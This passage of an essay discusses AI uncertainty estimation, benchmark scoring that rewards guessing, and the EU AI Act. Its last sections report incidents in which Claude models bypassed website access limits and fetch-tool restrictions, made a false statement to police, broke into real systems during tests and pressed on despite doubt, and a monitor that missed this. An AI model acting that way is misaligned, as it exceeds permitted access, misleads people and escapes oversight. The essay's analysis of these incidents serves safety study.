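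The problem may lie partly in how models express their uncertainty. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), which cites both Groningen studies, compares two models' stated and internal confidence on degraded images. If internal confidence is reliable, as the title implies, a developer with access to the network could use it to decide when the model should abstain, but a customer who sees only the text could not.

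### Tests that reward guessing

In a 2021 survey, Valdenegro-Toro blamed the lack of uncertainty estimates mostly on the computation they require and on missing tools. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives another explanation for language models: developers compete on tests that reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues begin with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can only know them if it has seen them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. A well-calibrated model can still make these errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that never makes them must be miscalibrated, meaning its probabilities no longer match the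 text it learned from. For example, a model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors but is a poor model of language. Calibration therefore doesn't prevent false answers unless the system also declines to answer when its confidence is low.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than declining even when p is 1%. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

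They propose that each question should state a confidence target t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then gains from answering only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t.

With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. This is the same kind of rule as the one for deferring cases to a person. The model doesn't have to state a number. Testers can vary the target and check whether the model declines to answer more often as the target rises.

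Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best strategy under the usual scoring of language models. This strengthens Valdenegro-Toro's case, because it means that overconfident answers are not unavoidable in these models. It also means that better uncertainty methods may not be enough, since a developer who adopts one can rank lower on leaderboards. But Kalai and colleagues did not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules, so it is still unknown how much of the overconfidence comes from the tests.

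The effect of later training is also unclear. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Borszukovszki and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings rewards confident language. Yet Tao and colleagues found that the post-trained versions of Qwen3 had better uncertainty estimates than the base versions on all three measures. Both results can be true, because the charts show the probability of the answer letter alone, while Tao's measures cover the whole response.

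### How often current models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises guessing, in November 2025. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its main score, the index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer does not lower it. This scoring rule corresponds to what Kalai calls a confidence target of 50%.

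The firm also publishes what it calls the hallucination rate. This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. At launch, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, according to *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

A low rate can come from knowing what one doesn't know, or just from declining a lot. A model that declined every question would score 0%. In September 2026 the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%, belonged to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The published figures for three other models, converted to results per 100 questions, show why accuracy matters:

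| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 74% |

*AA-Omniscience* reports accuracy and hallucination rates for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku. Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, but its answers were no more likely to be right. Fable 5.1 guessed on nearly three quarters of the questions it could not answer correctly, but its answers were by far the most reliable of the three models'.

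The rate also unfairly treats every wrong answer as a guess, even when the model had good reason to be confident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% sure of its answer on 90 questions out of 100 and declines the other ten. It gets 81 right and nine wrong. Its hallucination rate is 47%, or nine of the 19 questions it didn't answer correctly, which looks poor even though the model did exactly what Valdenegro-Toro asks.

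Still, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. So developers can get a model to decline more often when it would have been wrong, without the user needing an ensemble.

### Questions back to the user

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment*, challenge the division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic, beginning with its conflicting definitions. Suppose a model has narrowed the possibilities to two, one in which the answer is certainly yes and one in which it is certainly no. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the possibilities would call it maximal, while those who define it by how many possibilities remain would call it almost zero.

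The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is harder to maintain in a conversation. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer depends on the country. No amount of training data would settle that, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the model can remove it by asking which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study that found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a dataset of Google searches. They want models to detect missing information, ask for it when that is worth the user's time, and explain any remaining doubt in words, including the possible answers.

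This counts against Valdenegro-Toro's demand that every application use methods for epistemic uncertainty, and Kirchhof and colleagues cite his 2022 results as evidence that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty cannot be cleanly separated. It weakens his broader argument much less. A robot that takes a new picture when something blocks its view already does what Kirchhof and colleagues recommend, since it gathers information to remove an uncertainty that more training could not. They also accept that numbers work better than explanations when another program has to decide whether to abstain.

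Language models now also work as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) object in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most research on uncertainty still tests single questions. Both Groningen studies have this limitation. If an agent takes 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, it gets all of them right only 36% of the time, so a level of confidence that would be reassuring for a single answer is too low for each step of a long task. The agent also has to express its doubt before it acts, because stopping is of little use after it has deleted the wrong files.

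## The EU AI Act proposal and the place of uncertainty in AI safety

Developers have little reason to build models that express uncertainty when tests reward guessing, but a law could give them one. In *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024), Valdenegro-Toro and Radina Stoykova, a legal scholar at Groningen, argue that uncertainty estimation should be a required component of general-purpose models used in the real world. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. The two propose uncertainty estimation as a way to comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024.

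They open with two cases of harm from invented answers. An American lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a court filing that cited cases that did not exist, and a Canadian airline had to honour a refund policy its chatbot had made up.

### How the proposal fits the Act

The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, employment and law enforcement. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova go through Articles 9 to 15 and propose a use for uncertainty estimates in each:

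| Article | Subject | Proposed use | Drawback they acknowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Flag answers that are likely to be wrong | No guarantee on unfamiliar data |
| 10 | Data | Find poor labels and gaps in the training data | Needs further steps |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Report the method and its calibration | Developers may avoid these methods because of the computation |
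| 12 | Record-keeping | Log the confidence of each answer | More data to store and interpret |
| 13 | Transparency | Tell users how far to trust an answer | Extra computation and energy |
| 14 | Human oversight | Help a person spot errors and misuse | Extra computation and energy |
| 15 | Accuracy and robustness | Detect faults and unfamiliar inputs | Extra computation and energy |

Uncertainty estimation fits Articles 13 and 14 best. A recruiter who knows how likely a job applicant's score is to be wrong can use it more sensibly and review the doubtful cases herself. But Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova don't say how well calibrated a model would have to be, and a mandatory standard would need a figure. A provider could easily get around a limit on expected calibration error alone by adding test questions on which the model is already well calibrated.

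Uncertainty estimation fits the requirements of Article 10 least well. Finding poor labels requires separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova rely on his 2022 paper for this, but in later work with Ivo de Jong he found the existing methods unreliable. Article 10 also covers where the data came from and whom they represent, and a provider has to document both regardless of the model's confidence. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova accept that uncertainty estimates meet the article only in part and do not directly address bias.

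Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova point out that under recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should not have to do specific additional training to address foreseeable misuse. They object that reducing misuse always takes additional training, which is an overstatement because a provider can also filter a model's outputs. Still, the recital makes it harder to read Article 9 as requiring a provider to retrain a model as an ensemble.

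They make a legal argument that uncertainty estimates would be useful. They conclude that they have "demonstrated" a practical way to comply, but the paper contains no experiments, and its one graph, of uncertainty quality against computation, shows synthetic results. The evidence is mixed on whether a large language model can produce good enough uncertainty estimates.

### Who has to comply, and when

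Articles 9 to 15 apply to high-risk systems, not to every general-purpose model. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sets out who has which duties. A company that builds a language model into recruitment software is the provider of a high-risk system, so it is responsible for risk management, documentation and human oversight. The developer of the language model must comply with Article 53, which mostly concerns documentation, and also with Article 55 if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova recognise this difference and note that the Act encourages others to apply the high-risk requirements voluntarily.

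Articles 9 to 15 of the Act would probably not have applied to either of the two opening cases. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not a lawyer's own research, and it does not mention airline customer service.

The division of duties creates a practical problem that the paper does not discuss. The recruitment company has to make its system's output interpretable, but only the developer can train more copies of the language model or run it with dropout. The company can prompt the model to state its confidence, but such figures have weaknesses. A more promising route is Article 53, which requires developers to give companies that build on their models information about what those models can and cannot do. This information could include calibration results for different kinds of task.

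An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

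For the next year, any legal pressure to estimate uncertainty could come only from the general-purpose rules. Articles 53 and 55 do not explicitly require developers to estimate confidence in individual answers. More specific measures belong in the code of practice that accompanies them, so a standard like the one Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova propose would fit best there. It would still not be strictly mandatory, because developers can show compliance by other adequate means.

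### The computation dilemma

The dilemma in the paper's title comes from how the Act identifies systemic risk. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Suppose that training one model takes 3×10²⁴ operations, well under the threshold. A deep ensemble of five such models takes 1.5×10²⁵, which is over it, so the law presumes that the ensemble is more dangerous even though the developer added the extra models as a safety measure. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova worry that this will discourage developers from adding such measures, and ask whether the count should exclude computation that serves legal compliance.

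An ensemble of five changes a model's legal status only if a single member takes between 2×10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations to train. If members take less, the whole ensemble stays under the threshold, and if they take more, each one exceeds it alone. The paper's stated focus is models like GPT-4, which it places in the systemic-risk group. An ensemble would not change their legal category, but it would multiply the cost of training by five, which is a much stronger reason not to build one.

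Whether uncertainty estimation pushes a model over the Act's threshold also depends on the method. Monte Carlo dropout adds nearly all its extra computation when people use the model, but the threshold counts only training computation. The paper also describes methods that need only one network and about 10% more computation, although some of them work only for classification. An extra 10% would push a model over the threshold only if it started above about 9.1×10²⁴ operations, and the Commission accepts estimates of training computation with a 30% margin of error.

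The dilemma therefore applies mainly to ensembles. Dropout avoids it, but the paper gives 10 to 50 runs per answer as typical, so a chatbot with dropout needs 10 to 50 times the computation for as long as it is in use. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova count energy use as a major limitation of their proposal, and for dropout that objection is stronger than the legal one.

The Commission's guidelines, published a year after the paper, partly answer its question about what to count. Their general rule is that developers should include all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. The annex on counting does not mention ensembles or dropout, so one has to reason from the cases it does cover. If a developer trains several models and merges their weights (the numbers a network learns) into one model, the training of all of them counts. An ensemble keeps its members' weights separate and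 averages their answers, but the average is usually more accurate than one member's answer, which suggests that the training of all five members should count too. A developer could reply that it has five models, each under the threshold.

The developer would have a better case if users received one member's answer and the other four were used only to measure disagreement. The Commission excludes purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations, and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training. The four extra members would closely resemble these. Basing the exemption on capability also seems better than exempting everything done for compliance, because otherwise a developer could build a more powerful ensemble and call it a safety measure.

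None of this is settled, since the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. A model that passes 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can contest that presumption.

Smaller developers may face a similar problem at a lower threshold. The Commission treats more than 10²³ training operations as a sign that a language-generating model is general-purpose. An ensemble of five models trained with 3×10²² operations each would pass that mark, and the extra paperwork would burden a start-up more than OpenAI. The guidelines offer more protection here, because a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose however much computation went into it, and combining five copies does not widen that set.

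### Uncertainty about answers, theories and goals

In the 2021 paper and lectures and the 2024 paper, Valdenegro-Toro treats safety as a matter of errors, accidents and misplaced trust. Many AI safety researchers also worry about alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and some think that a failure could lead to human extinction. Valdenegro-Toro does not appear to have commented publicly on extinction risk, alignment or proposals to pause AI development. His University of Groningen profile lists two media appearances, a podcast called *Hacia Afuera* from January 2023 and a March 2026 piece about planning trips with AI. His papers on uncertainty are compatible with almost any view of the larger risks, so readers can't infer his own view from them.

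Researchers who work on those larger risks often want reliable uncertainty estimates too. Tim Rudner and Helen Toner wrote a 2024 brief on them for *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They mean much the same by uncertainty as Valdenegro-Toro does. They treat it as one of several parts of AI safety, and an earlier brief in the series covers specification, the problem of giving a system an objective that matches what its designers want.

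Yoshua Bengio and colleagues give uncertainty a more central role in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. It forms theories to explain what it observes and answers questions by weighing what the theories predict. One of its jobs would be to check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose one theory has a 90% probability and predicts that a command is harmless, while another has a 10% probability and predicts the command will destroy a hospital's records. A system that used only the best theory would let the command through. The Scientist AI would report a 10% chance of harm, and a rule that blocks anything above 1% would stop the command.

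For Stuart Russell and colleagues, the machine should be unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. If U is the value of the action to the person and switching off is worth zero, then

value of acting = E[U]

value of letting the person decide = E[max(U, 0)]

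where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The second formula assumes that the person allows the action exactly when U is positive. Suppose the robot sees a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting has an expected value of 2. Letting the person decide is worth 6, because the person stops the robot in the bad case.

A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 gains nothing by asking. If the person also makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, asking is worth only 8 to that robot, so it does better by acting. For the unsure robot, asking the same fallible person is still worth 4, twice as much as acting. Overconfidence is therefore dangerous here too, because a robot that is wrongly certain of what people want has no reason to let them stop it.

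Valdenegro-Toro's methods are hard to apply to these proposals. To check whether a model is calibrated, he needs many cases with known answers, such as labelled photographs or maths problems. Nobody has a comparable set of real AI catastrophes against which to check a predicted 1% chance of one. The robot's beliefs about U are also hard to check against known answers, because people disagree about what they want or change their minds.

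### When a confident system is right but shouldn't act

The 2024 paper overstates what uncertainty estimation can do about fake news. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova write that if someone tricks ChatGPT into generating fake news, a model with uncertainty estimation "will provide proof that the output might be incorrect". But a model that writes a false story on request has not made a mistake about the world. Five ensemble members could agree closely on how to write such a story, which would show only that the text suits the request. A model can also look very uncertain when nothing is wrong. For example, a model asked for a poem may look uncertain because it can continue the poem in many good ways.

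A developer could add a separate step that estimates how likely each claim in the finished story is to be true. Good uncertainty estimates would help with that. But the person who ordered the fake news would receive any warning and could delete it before publishing.

AI agents raise a similar difficulty when they get around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude did this instead of stopping. In some, Claude reached data that a website had put behind an access token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. Suppose Claude had been 99% confident that a shortened link would load a page, and such links did load 99% of the time. Claude's confidence would have been perfectly calibrated, but it would not have indicated that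 Claude was not supposed to load the page.

One case in the report is closer to the errors that uncertainty estimation can catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description in a homicide case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Claude had seen nobody, so an estimate of the probability that its statement was true should have been near zero. But Claude was filling in a form, and a confidence score for how well it filled in the form would not have measured whether the statement was true.

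Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This response did not depend on what Claude was unsure about.

Defenders of uncertainty estimation can reasonably reply that an agent can be unsure of its authority as well as its answer. The rule for deferring hard cases works for permission too, so the agent would act only when it is sure enough that it is allowed to. Developers can test this confidence in a mock environment, where they know which actions they have permitted.

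Evidence from more serious incidents gives the reply some support. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access. When researchers reran parts of the incidents with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

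Claude Mythos 5 responded differently. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Better uncertainty estimates would not have been enough for this model, because it carried on after expressing the relevant doubt. The software in the Tempe crash had a similar weakness.

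Mythos 5 also judged its own situation poorly. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to copies of the model that had not been working on the task, they were much more likely to recognise the systems as real. This is a reason to get the estimate from a separate model, as Bengio and colleagues propose, and to have software outside the agent enforce the stop. The separate model also needs direct access to the evidence. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads an agent's reasoning, would have missed the incident because it accepted the agent's conclusion that the systems were simulated.
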